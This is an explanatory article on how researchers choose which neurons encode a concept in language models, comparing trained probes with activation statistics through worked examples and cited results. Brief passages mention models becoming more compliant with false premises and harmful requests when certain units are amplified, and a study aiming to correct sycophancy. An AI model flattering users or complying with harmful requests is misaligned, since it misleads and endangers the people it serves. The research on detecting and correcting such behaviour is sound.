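# Choosing which neurons to study in a language model: trained probes or activation statistics

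## What does it mean to choose neurons for a concept?

A language model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. Researchers call the list an activation vector and each position in it a neuron. Since at least 2015, they have tried to identify which neurons encode a given property of the text, such as the tense of a verb, the language of a sentence or the sentiment of a review. Two methods are common, and they often pick different neurons. In one, the researcher trains a small classifier on the activations and uses it to identify which neurons matter. In the other, the researcher compares each neuron's activations on examples with and without the property, which requires no training.

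Take a researcher who wants the neurons that carry verb tense in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its standard version has twelve layers, and each layer passes on a vector of 768 numbers per word, the hidden state. She collects sentences whose verbs linguists have marked as past or present, runs them through the model, stops at one layer and writes down the 768 numbers that stand for each verb. A miniature of the resulting table, with invented numbers, looks like this:

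| Verb | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | … | Neuron 768 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walked | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | … | 0.4 | past |
| was | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | … | 0.5 | past |
| sang | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | … | 0.3 | past |
| walks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | … | 0.5 | present |
| is | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | … | 0.3 | present |
| sings | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | … | 0.4 | present |

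Both procedures start from this table. A probe is a classifier that learns to predict the label from the numbers in a row, while the language model stays frozen. A ranking orders the 768 neurons by their estimated relevance to the label, and the top-k set is the first k of them. A probe-based ranking uses the trained classifier's weights or its performance on subsets of neurons. A direct activation ranking uses a statistic computed from each column, such as the difference between its average over past-tense rows and its average over present-tense rows.

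The literature calls the label column a concept, and almost anything that a person can annotate can be one. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) gives the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA" five rows of labels, for suffixes, parts of speech, meaning and two kinds of syntax. The activations are the same under all five. Researchers also have to decide what counts as the absence of a concept. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) contrasts a concept with every other word in the corpus, for example country names with all words that are not country names. Our researcher contrasts past verbs with present ones. If she had contrasted past verbs with all other words, her top neurons might have marked verbs in general rather than tense.

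### Two things called a neuron

The 768 columns above are coordinates of the hidden state, but many recent papers use "neuron" for something else. Inside every layer sits a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). It expands the hidden state into a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of that vector separately, and projects the result back down. Each entry of the longer vector is an MLP unit, and BERT has 3,072 of them per layer. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write the step for GPT-style models roughly as follows, leaving out the attention part of the layer:

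$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{proj}}\,a^{(\ell)} + b_{\text{proj}}, \qquad a^{(\ell)} = \sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(h^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{fc}\big)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ holds the MLP activations, $\gamma$ normalises, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned weights. Some researchers rank the entries of $h$ and others the entries of $a$. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) attribute the first usage to the probing tradition in language processing and the second to some work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what networks compute.

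An MLP unit that switches on adds its column of $W_{\text{proj}}$ to the hidden state $h$, which generally shifts all 768 coordinates a little. A coordinate of $h$ holds the running sum of what every earlier layer has added to it. Setting an MLP unit to zero therefore removes that unit's contribution to all the coordinates, while setting a coordinate to zero removes every earlier layer's contribution to that coordinate.

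Another argument holds that only MLP units deserve individual attention. Suppose someone rotates the hidden-state space, so that each new coordinate is a blend of the old ones, and adjusts the surrounding weight matrices to compensate. Apart from details of normalisation, the model computes the same thing as before, but "neuron 3" now refers to a different quantity. This does not work for MLP units, because $\sigma$ acts on each of them separately. Gurnee and colleagues say that MLP units form a privileged basis. They see no reason to expect properties of the input to line up with single hidden-state coordinates, except through quirks of optimisation. Those quirks may not be small. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) found two hidden-state coordinates of multilingual BERT that largely separate English past from present tense.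 So the argument does not rule out meaningful hidden-state coordinates, but finding tense in a few entries of $h$ does not show how many entries of $a$ are needed to represent it.

### The search for the best k

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, state the researcher's task as a search. For a chosen k, she wants the set of k neurons that together contain more information about the label than any other set of that size. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues make "information" measurable. They score a set by the probability that a probe restricted to it assigns to the correct labels of verbs it has not seen:

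$$C^{\star} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{C \subseteq D,\ |C| \le k}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta_C}\big(\pi^{(n)} \mid h_C^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $D$ is the full list of neurons, $h_C^{(n)}$ is the nth verb's activation vector restricted to the neurons in $C$, $\pi^{(n)}$ is that verb's label, and $\theta_C$ is the parameters of the probe for $C$. Accuracy or mutual information could replace the log-probability as the score, and the highest-scoring set might then be different.

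The neurons that best predict a concept individually may not be the ones that best predict it together. In the miniature table, a cut at 0.5 on either neuron 1 or neuron 2 sorts five of the six verbs correctly, while the best cut on neuron 3 or neuron 4 sorts only four. But neurons 1 and 2 both misclassify *sang*, and no linear probe on the two of them sorts all six verbs correctly. Neuron 3 is larger than neuron 4 in every past-tense row and smaller in every present-tense row, so a probe that subtracts neuron 4 from neuron 3 sorts all six correctly. The best pair therefore excludes both of the best single neurons. No ranking of the four can be right for both k = 1 and k = 2, because the top two neurons in a ranking always include the top one.

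To be sure of the best set she would have to score whole sets. Among 768 neurons there are 294,528 pairs and about 75 million triples, which a computer can work through if the score is cheap. Sets of ten are another matter:

$$\binom{768}{10} \approx 1.85 \times 10^{22}$$

At a billion sets per second, the search would take nearly 600,000 years for one concept in one layer. The layer's 768 neurons can be ranked in 768! ways, a number with 1,885 digits. An exact shortcut is unlikely because the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case without its running time exploding as the problem grows.

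It takes less computation to build the set greedily, adding whichever neuron helps most at each step. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues estimate that picking 50 neurons from 768 this way takes on the order of 38,400 probes if every candidate set needs its own trained probe. In the miniature table, greedy selection would go wrong at the first step by taking neuron 1 or 2. Gurnee and colleagues come closest to an exact answer, with an optimisation method that can prove its choice is the best for a linear probe. The proof is feasible only for small k, and to save time they first keep only the neurons with the largest mean differences, which could well discard neurons 3 and 4 before the search begins. Every practical method approximates somewhere, so two methods can disagree even if neither contains an error.

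### What a selected set is supposed to show

Suppose the researcher now has ten neurons. If she wants to know whether tense can be decoded from them, she can train a probe on those ten alone and test it on verbs it wasn't trained on. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues ran this kind of test across 36 languages. They found that, on average, about 35 of BERT's 768 coordinates were enough to recover a reasonable share of the information about a grammatical property, and further coordinates added little.

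She checks separately whether each of the ten neurons responds to tense, by looking at one column at a time. Neurons 3 and 4 together decode tense perfectly, but individually they hardly respond to it. A neuron may also respond to other things as well as the concept. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, Gurnee and colleagues found an MLP neuron that activates on all passive verbs in their data, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. A probe for passive verbs picks it out, but it would be wrong to call it the passive-verb neuron.

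A table of activations and labels can't show whether the model uses the ten neurons when it predicts words, because it contains none of the model's outputs. To find out, the researcher has to change the neurons' activations and see how the outputs change. Antverg and Belinkov ask for a specific effect, so an intervention on tense should turn "sleeps" into "slept", the same verb in another tense. If the model produces some unrelated word, the neurons affected its output, but not tense in particular. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same logic to MLP units chosen for a language. It replaces a unit's activation with its average over the other languages and measures how much worse the model then predicts text in the language under test.

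It also matters whether the output being measured comes from the language model itself or from a probe trained on it. Blicharz and Grunwald selected hidden-state coordinates that help to tell machine-written from human-written text. When they copied the activations of those coordinates from machine-written texts into human-written ones, between 1 and 8 per cent of the predictions flipped to "machine", at least nine times the rate for random coordinates. These predictions came from a probe they had trained on top of BERT, so the result shows what a detector built on BERT relies on, but not what BERT does with those coordinates in its own word predictions.

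A recent dispute over hallucination, the production of plausible but false answers, shows that neurons can predict a concept well even when there is only weak evidence that the model uses them. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to select fewer than 0.1 per cent of a model's MLP units and reported that these predict when the model will hallucinate. Amplifying the units also made models more compliant with false premises and harmful requests. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the selection with stricter labels on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. Nine units out of 348,160 still predicted hallucination, with a detection score of 0.811 on general-knowledge questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence that the model uses these units was weaker. Silencing them lowered its accuracy from 0.496 to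 0.472, only one percentage point below the 0.482 that resulted from silencing random units in the same layers.

The results did not support the idea that these particular units are *the* hallucination neurons. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected units correlated strongly with units the probe had not selected, and repeating the selection on resampled data produced only partly overlapping sets. A probe can decode a concept from ten neurons even when ten others would also have worked.

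### Purposes and origins

How much of this a researcher must establish depends on what she wants the neurons for. If she wants to monitor a model for hallucinations, she only needs neurons that still predict them on new inputs. Gao and colleagues' probe reached 78.4 per cent accuracy on general-knowledge questions with Mistral-7B, against 61.7 per cent for the same number of random neurons. With Llama-3.1-8B and questions about invented entities, however, its accuracy fell to 43.1 per cent, below that of the random neurons. If she wants to prune, she needs to know whether the other neurons can be left out. Sajjad and colleagues describe work that kept under a tenth of the neurons as input features for several tasks and retained more than 97 per cent of the performance.

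Choosing neurons for editing is more demanding, because changing them must change the model's output. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Anthony Bau and colleagues changed the tense, number and gender of machine translations by altering the activations of individual neurons. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) aims to correct sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, by using probe weights to find units linked to it. The paper also uses "neurons" for the units of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained on the model's activations. Explaining how a model handles tense is the most demanding, because it requires showing both where the information is and what the model does with it.

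Researchers first looked for neurons by inspecting activations visually. Andrej Karpathy and colleagues plotted activations in 2015 and, as Sajjad and colleagues recount, found neurons that track a word's position in the sentence and others that switch on inside quotes and brackets. A year later Jiwei Li and colleagues found neurons for negation and for words that intensify a sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews and then fitted a sentiment classifier to its 4,096 units. A simple threshold on one unit classified film reviews with 92.30 per cent accuracy, against 92.88 per cent for all 4,096, and fixing that unit's value steered the tone of the text the network wrote. Bau and colleagues then found their tense neurons in translation systems. In 2019 Fahim Dalvi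 and colleagues made the search systematic by ranking neurons by their weights in a linear probe, and a year later Torroba Hennigen and colleagues ranked them by how well a different probe performed on growing subsets of neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2022) objected that such studies used the same probe to produce a ranking and to evaluate it, and that they measured what a probe can recover without testing what the model uses. Their own ranking, by differences in mean activation, usually did worse than the other two when they evaluated the rankings with probes, but mostly did better when they altered the chosen neurons and measured the effect on BERT's word predictions.

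## How does a trained probe rank neurons?

A researcher who has trained a probe on verb tense can rank neurons by the probe's weights or by how well the probe predicts tense from only some of the neurons. Ranking by weight takes less computation, but it assumes that the neurons with large weights matter most.

### Reading the weights

The usual probe is logistic regression. For each value of the label, here past and present, it has one weight per neuron. It multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the products, and turns the totals into probabilities:

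$$P_\theta(l \mid \mathbf{z}) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot \mathbf{z})}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot \mathbf{z})}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the activation vector and $\theta_l$ holds the weights for label $l$. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A neuron whose weight is close to zero hardly affects the prediction, so the researcher sorts the neurons by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) describes a neuron in a translation model with strongly positive activations on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative ones on past-tense verbs such as "misappropriated". A probe can give this neuron a positive weight for the present-tense label and a negative weight for the past-tense label.

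With 768 weights and a limited number of verbs, many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights, and the choice of penalty affects the ranking. The general form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid \mathbf{z}_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

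where $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of their squares, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how heavily each counts. With $\lambda_2 = 0$ this is an L1 penalty, with $\lambda_1 = 0$ an L2 penalty, and with both above zero an elastic net. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* credits the L1 ranking to Radford and colleagues, the L2 ranking to Yair Lakretz and colleagues, and the elastic-net ranking to Dalvi and colleagues.

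Shrinking a weight $\theta$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the L1 penalty by $\lambda_1\varepsilon$, however small the weight already is. It reduces the L2 penalty by about $2\lambda_2|\theta|\varepsilon$, which approaches zero as the weight does. So L1 sets many weights to exactly zero, while L2 leaves nearly every neuron with some weight.

L1 and L2 penalties also treat duplicate neurons differently. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on the pair. The L1 penalty is $2\lambda_1$ whether one neuron takes all the weight or each takes 1. The L2 penalty is $4\lambda_2$ in the first case and $2\lambda_2$ in the second, so L2 splits the weight evenly. If instead one neuron predicts the label slightly better, L1 tends to give it all the weight, and the other drops to the bottom of the ranking. A high rank under L1 therefore means the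 probe could not do as well by shifting the neuron's weight to others, whereas a high rank under L2 means only that the neuron predicts the label, and other neurons may carry the same signal.

Dalvi and colleagues wanted to find both kinds of neuron, so they used the elastic net and called the procedure linguistic correlation analysis. They studied hidden-state coordinates of recurrent networks, an older design than BERT's. For a given label, they sorted the neurons by absolute weight and added up their shares of the total, or weight mass, in that order. If the absolute weights for past tense are 5, 3, 1 and 1, the first neuron has 50 per cent of the weight mass and the first two together have 80 per cent.

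Ranking neurons for a whole set of labels, such as all parts of speech, takes a further loop:

1. Start with a small percentage of the weight mass.
2. For each label, take the top neurons that together hold that percentage.
3. Append any neurons that are not yet in the ranking.
4. Raise the percentage and repeat until it reaches 100.

Each label's strongest neurons enter the joint ranking early, but labels whose weight is spread over many neurons contribute more of them. Dalvi and colleagues counted the top neurons that together hold 25 per cent of each label's weight mass, and found several dozen for nouns, fewer than ten for the end-of-sentence mark and a couple for the months of the year. The top of a joint ranking may therefore consist largely of neurons for nouns and verbs. A researcher interested only in tense does better to rank neurons for tense alone.

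Ranking the neurons requires training only one probe, but choosing the penalties requires more, because each pair of $\lambda$ values needs its own probe. Dalvi and colleagues tried nine values of each for English part-of-speech tagging, so they trained 81 probes. Without a penalty, the probe reached 94.01 per cent accuracy. Setting $\lambda_2$ to 0.01 lowered this to 91.28 per cent, while setting $\lambda_1$ to 0.01 lowered it to 47.73 per cent. They chose 0.00001 for both and used it for every other task.

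### Does the order mean anything?

To check the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the top or bottom neurons and set the rest to zero, leaving the trained probe as it was. They then repeated the test with a new probe trained on just the neurons they had kept. The results for English parts of speech in the translation model, where a probe on all neurons scored 93.5 per cent, were as follows:

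| Neurons kept | Same probe, others set to zero | New probe on these neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |
| Top 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5 | 87.2 |

The ranking looks very sharp in the middle column because that column measures how much the first probe depended on these neurons, which is close to what the weights already recorded. With a new probe, the lowest-ranked fifth of the neurons comes within four points of the highest-ranked fifth. A low rank shows that the first probe could work without the neuron, but it is weak evidence that the neuron lacks information about the label.

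A baseline that uses no neurons and just guesses each word's most frequent tag gets 91.6 per cent on the same data. A probe could therefore score well largely by recognising words, and its weights would then point to neurons that identify words rather than grammar.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to BERT and three other models, and replaced the manual choice of penalties with a score:

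$$S(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = \alpha(A_t - A_b) - \beta(A_z - A_l)$$

$A_t$ is the probe's accuracy when only its top 20 per cent of neurons are kept and the rest are set to zero, and $A_b$ is the same for the bottom 20 per cent. $A_z$ is the accuracy of a probe without penalties, and $A_l$ is that of the probe under test. The first bracket raises the score when the ranking is sharp, and the second lowers it when the penalties reduce accuracy. Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, penalties that reduce accuracy by three points still raise the score if they widen the gap between top and bottom by more than three points.

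Durrani and colleagues then evaluated their rankings by the same gap. For parts of speech in BERT, the top fifth of the neurons gave 90.16 per cent accuracy, a random fifth 28.45 and the bottom fifth 16.86. Some of that difference arises because the search picked the penalties that made it large. The order of the neurons made little difference on a harder task, in which each word's tag describes how it combines with its neighbours. The top fifth gave 75.13 per cent on that task and a random fifth 71.11.

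A better test of the ranking is how few neurons a new probe needs to nearly match the original's accuracy. Durrani and colleagues trained a probe on all 9,984 neurons (hidden-state coordinates) in BERT's thirteen layers, counting the input layer. They then trained new probes on the top 1 per cent of neurons, the top 2 per cent and so on until the accuracy came within half a point of the original. Predicting parts of speech took about 400 neurons, which gave 95.86 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.04 per cent for all 9,984. The harder task took about 1,500. When they allowed a loss of two points, 250 neurons were enough for parts of speech and 698 for the harder task.

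They also checked for memorisation with a control task, which gives each word a random tag so that a probe can only succeed by remembering words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech in BERT, selectivity rose from 14.45 with all neurons to 31.68 with the selected 400. The probe on all neurons got 81.6 per cent of the random tags right and the smaller probe got 64.2 per cent, so selecting neurons reduced memorisation but much of it remained.

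Torroba Hennigen and colleagues doubted that weights were a safe basis for ranking neurons. They suspected, without testing this, that such rankings are sensitive to collinearity (neurons carrying overlapping signals), variance and regularisation (the penalty). The twin neurons above illustrate the effects of collinearity and regularisation. To see the effect of variance, suppose neuron 1's activations were all ten times larger. A probe without a penalty would make the same predictions if neuron 1's weight were one-tenth the size, so neuron 1 would fall in the ranking although it carried the same information. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before training removes this problem. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues preferred to rank neurons by what a probe can predict from them instead of by their weights.

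### Scoring sets with a Gaussian probe

Ranking by performance means scoring many sets of neurons, and a new probe for each set would take too long. A probe trained on all 768 neurons can't simply stand in for the others, since its weights assume that all 768 are present. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided the problem with a probe that describes the activations themselves. For each value $v$ of the label, it fits a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to the activation vectors of the words with that value. It then gets the probability of a label from Bayes' rule:

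$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v,C}, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v',C}, \Sigma_{v',C})}$$

Here $p(v)$ is how common the value is, $\mu_v$ lists each neuron's average, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ records how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together. The subscript $C$ marks the set of neurons under test.

If a group of quantities follows a multivariate Gaussian, any subset of them does too, with the same means and covariances. A researcher can therefore get the probe for neurons 3 and 4 without retraining, by taking their two entries from $\mu_v$ and their two-by-two block from $\Sigma_v$. A logistic regression probe has to be retrained for each subset, because the best weight for neuron 3 depends on which other neurons the probe can use.

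The miniature table in the previous section shows what the covariances add. Neuron 3 averages 0.83 on past-tense verbs and 0.73 on present-tense ones, and neuron 4 has the same two averages the other way round. Each varies within a tense by about 0.45, so the 0.1 gap between either neuron's averages is almost useless alone. But the two neurons rise and fall together from verb to verb. The covariance matrix captures this, so a Gaussian probe given both neurons can use the small, steady difference between them. Each label value has its own covariance matrix, so the probe can also use a neuron with the same average in both tenses if it varies more in one than in the other.

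The Gaussian formula requires estimating many quantities. With 768 neurons, each covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. When there are fewer verbs than neurons, the matrix has no inverse and the formula cannot be computed. The same would happen in the miniature table, where neurons 3 and 4 always differ by exactly 0.1. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore combined the data with a prior, a mild starting assumption that the neurons vary independently, and left out label values with fewer than 100 distinct words.

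Once the Gaussians are fitted, the greedy search can score each set of neurons by its log-probability on held-out verbs without training another probe. To select 50 neurons, the search scores 768 single neurons, then the 767 pairs that contain the best one, and so on, for a total of 37,175 sets. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the whole procedure takes minutes or even seconds on a consumer graphics card.

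A neuron's rank here depends on the neurons above it. The fifth neuron is the one that most improved the predictions once the first four were in the set. A near-copy of the top neuron may rank very low, even if it predicts tense almost as well on its own.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues measured the information in a set of neurons by normalised mutual information, which is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the activations remove, from 0 to 1. They preferred it to accuracy because accuracy can make a probe look better than it is. On Latin, their probe averaged slightly over 65 per cent accuracy, but always guessing the most common value gives 65 per cent, and the mutual information was roughly zero.

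The finding that about 35 of 768 neurons suffice on average comes from running this procedure on the final layer of multilingual BERT. About ten were enough for fastText, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The best two fastText neurons had an average score of 0.306, about twice that of the best two in BERT, but at 50 neurons the gap had shrunk to 0.053. BERT seems to spread much the same grammatical information across more neurons. The figure of 35 depends on a greedy search and a Gaussian probe, so smaller sets that do as well may exist.

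### When activations are not Gaussian

Activations need not follow a Gaussian distribution. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show a pair of fastText neurons that carry grammatical number in Portuguese but whose joint distribution is clearly not Gaussian. Their probe did not rank the pair highly, and they found it only by fitting a distribution with heavier tails.

The mismatch also grows as neurons are added to the set. Extra neurons can't reduce the true information in a set, yet the Gaussian estimates began to fall after a certain number. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues dealt with this by reporting the best estimate for any smaller set inside the selected one. The problem looked much worse when Stańczak and colleagues scored random sets of BERT neurons. The average normalised mutual information was −1.20 for sets of 50 and −413.80 for sets of 500, although the true value can't be below zero.

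The same probe still tended to be more accurate than its competitors, but its errors were very confident, and a log-probability score penalizes confident errors heavily. The greedy search uses the same score to rank neurons, so a neuron with a few extreme activations can lose its place because of a handful of confident errors, even if it would have improved accuracy.

### One probe trained for all subsets

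Stańczak and colleagues looked for a probe that needs no bell curves but can still score any set without retraining. Their solution is to train an ordinary linear probe on constantly changing subsets of neurons. The subset $C$ is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the data do not record and that the method has to average over:

$$p_\theta(\pi \mid h) = \sum_{C \subseteq D} p_\theta(\pi \mid C, h)\,p(C)$$

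As before, $\pi$ is the label, $D$ is the full list of neurons and $\theta$ is the probe's weights. The prior $p(C)$ treats all subsets as equally likely. The sum has $2^{768}$ terms, so no computer can evaluate it. Instead, the method introduces a second distribution over subsets, $q_\phi(C)$, which it learns alongside the probe, and maximises a quantity that is never larger than the true log-likelihood:

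$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{C \sim q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(\pi^{(n)}, C \mid h^{(n)})\big] + H(q_\phi) \Big)$$

Each training step draws five subsets of neurons from $q_\phi$ and, for each one, sets all neurons outside it to zero. It then adjusts the probe's weights to make the correct labels more probable, and adjusts $q_\phi$ so that subsets that predicted well are drawn more often. The entropy term $H(q_\phi)$ discourages the distribution from settling on a single subset.

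The simpler version of $q_\phi$, Poisson sampling, includes each neuron independently with its own probability. The other version, conditional Poisson sampling, first draws the size of the subset, with every size equally likely, and then draws a subset of that size. Conditional Poisson sampling trains the probe more often on small subsets, but it takes longer to compute.

After training, Stańczak and colleagues rank neurons by selecting them greedily by log-probability on separate data, not directly from the learned distribution. The Gaussian probe's ranking is made the same way, and a high rank has the same meaning for both. The method requires one longer training run followed by the greedy search. For grammatical number in English, the Poisson version took a few minutes at most, while retraining a probe for every candidate set took several hours.

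Sharing one set of weights across all subsets makes the probe worse on each subset than a probe trained only on that subset. On random sets of 50 neurons, averaged over six grammatical properties, the conditional Poisson probe reached a normalised mutual information of 0.21, while a freshly trained probe reached 0.36. At 500 neurons, they reached 0.77 and 0.79. An ordinary linear probe, trained on all neurons and then tested with most of them set to zero, did far worse on small sets. Across all 29 combinations of language and property, it averaged −0.28 on sets of ten neurons, against 0.04 for the conditional Poisson probe. With all 768 neurons, it did slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.71.

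Stańczak and colleagues name this linear baseline after Dalvi and colleagues, but they selected its neurons greedily instead of ranking them by the probe's weights. The comparison shows that an ordinary linear probe is poor at scoring small sets of neurons, but it does not test the weight-based ranking.

The Poisson version later made a much larger survey practical. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues used it to pick the top 50 neurons for grammatical properties in 43 languages. They also kept different forms of the same word from appearing in both training and test data, which makes memorisation less useful. For the same property, two languages shared on average about ten of their top 50 neurons. Two random sets of 50 from a layer of 768 would share about three.

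The selection reflects something real in the model, though less for tense than for some other properties. In multilingual BERT, the selected neurons overlapped significantly in 40 per cent of language pairs for number but only 8 per cent for tense. The model may encode tense in different neurons for different languages. But if several neurons are near-copies of each other, a greedy search could also pick a different one for each language. The overlap figures can't distinguish between these two explanations.

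### Sparse probes

Gurnee and colleagues ranked MLP units instead of hidden-state coordinates, in the Pythia family of open models. The largest model has 16,384 units in each MLP layer, and they tested more than 100 concepts in seven models, so training even one slow probe per layer would have taken too much compute. Before training any probes, they therefore kept only the 1,024 units in each layer whose average activations differed most between text with the concept and text without it, or one unit in sixteen in the largest model.

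This first step ranks neurons directly by their activations, and the later steps use a probe, so the procedure is a hybrid of the two rules. A neuron that the first step filters out can't be recovered later. In the miniature table, the filter would remove neurons 3 and 4, whose averages differ by only 0.10 between the tenses, compared with 0.33 for neurons 1 and 2.

Gurnee and colleagues propose two methods for choosing among the units that remain after the filter. One, adaptive thresholding, trains a logistic regression probe with an elastic-net penalty on all of these units, keeps those with the largest absolute weights, and retrains on them, repeating the process with fewer units each time. Because the weights are relearned after each cut, a unit that shared its weight with a near-copy can gain weight when the copy is removed. An ordinary weight-based ranking doesn't allow for this, because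 it fixes the order once, with every unit still in the probe. In adaptive thresholding, a high rank means that the unit kept a large weight through successive cuts. The method requires training one probe per cut and gives the researcher a selected set of units for each size along the way.

Optimal sparse probing does not produce a ranking. For a chosen $k$, it looks for the best linear classifier that uses at most $k$ units. In standard notation the problem is roughly

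$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w \rVert_0 \le k$$

where $x_i$ is the activation vector of the $i$th example, $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on whether the concept is present, and $\lVert w \rVert_0$ counts the weights that are not zero. The first term, the hinge loss, is zero for examples that the classifier gets right by a clear margin. The algorithm uses cutting planes, which means that it builds up a lower bound on the loss from linear constraints while it searches for good sets. When the loss of the best set so far meets the bound, no other set of $k$ units can do better, and the search has proved its answer. Because it compares whole sets, the method can find combinations that a ranking misses.

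The proof covers less than the name suggests, because it shows only that a set is the best choice from the candidate units, for this loss on the training data and at one strength of the L2 penalty. To make the search feasible, Gurnee and colleagues gave it only the 50 units with the largest mean differences, which still leaves about 537 million sets of eight. They stopped the search after 60 seconds, and when it reached that limit, as it often did for larger $k$, there was no proof. They also often had to set the L2 penalty fairly high to speed up the search.

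They also compared the selection methods, though they left adaptive thresholding out. For each method they trained a new logistic regression probe on the selected units and measured its F1 score on new text. F1 combines the share of the probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it detects, and 1 is perfect. The scores are averages over models and concepts, using the best layer for each:

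| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 probe weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |
| Random units | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |

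The F-statistic and mutual information, like the mean difference, score each unit separately and train no probe. For a single unit, these three do as well as the optimal search, and only random choice does worse than the L1 weights. A large weight in a probe with a thousand inputs is evidently not the best guide to which unit works well alone. As $k$ grows, the methods that consider units jointly outperform those that score them separately, and at $k = 8$ the L1 weights lead the mean difference by 1.6 points. The L1 weights also beat optimal sparse probing there, which is possible because the optimal search has a time limit and its guarantee does not extend to F1 on new text.

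The differences are small partly because the filter limited every method to units that already had large mean differences. The comparison therefore leaves out cases in which a probe would have picked a unit with a small mean difference. If the filter applied to the random baseline too, as the description of the experiments implies, it would also help explain why eight random units reach 0.755.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for trying many values of $k$, and optimal sparse probing when the researcher needs a guarantee and has enough computing time. They also suggest using a fast method to find promising layers and units, then an optimal search to improve and verify the choice.

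## How can neurons be ranked from activations alone?

A researcher can rank neurons without a probe by computing one statistic for each neuron's column in her activation table and sorting the columns by it. This usually takes seconds and involves no penalty to tune, but she still has to choose the statistic. Common statistics give high scores to different behaviour, so they can put the same 768 neurons in quite different orders.

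### Gaps between averages

The mean-difference ranking, which Antverg and Belinkov call PROBELESS, gives neuron $j$ the score

$$r_j = \sum_{\{z,z'\}} \big|q_j(z) - q_j(z')\big|$$

where $q_j(z)$ is the neuron's average activation over all words with value $z$, and the sum runs over every pair of values. Tense has one pair here, so the score is just the gap between the past-tense and present-tense averages. With three values, such as masculine, feminine and neuter, the sum always comes to twice the distance between the highest and lowest averages. A neuron with averages of 0, 0 and 3 therefore ties with one whose averages are 0, 1.5 and 3, although the first singles out one gender and the second separates all three. Every value also counts equally, however few words have it, so a noisy average for a rare value can lift a neuron up the ranking.

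*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* uses the same name for a slightly different score, without the absolute value:

$$R(j, C) = \mu_j(C) - \mu_j(\hat{C})$$

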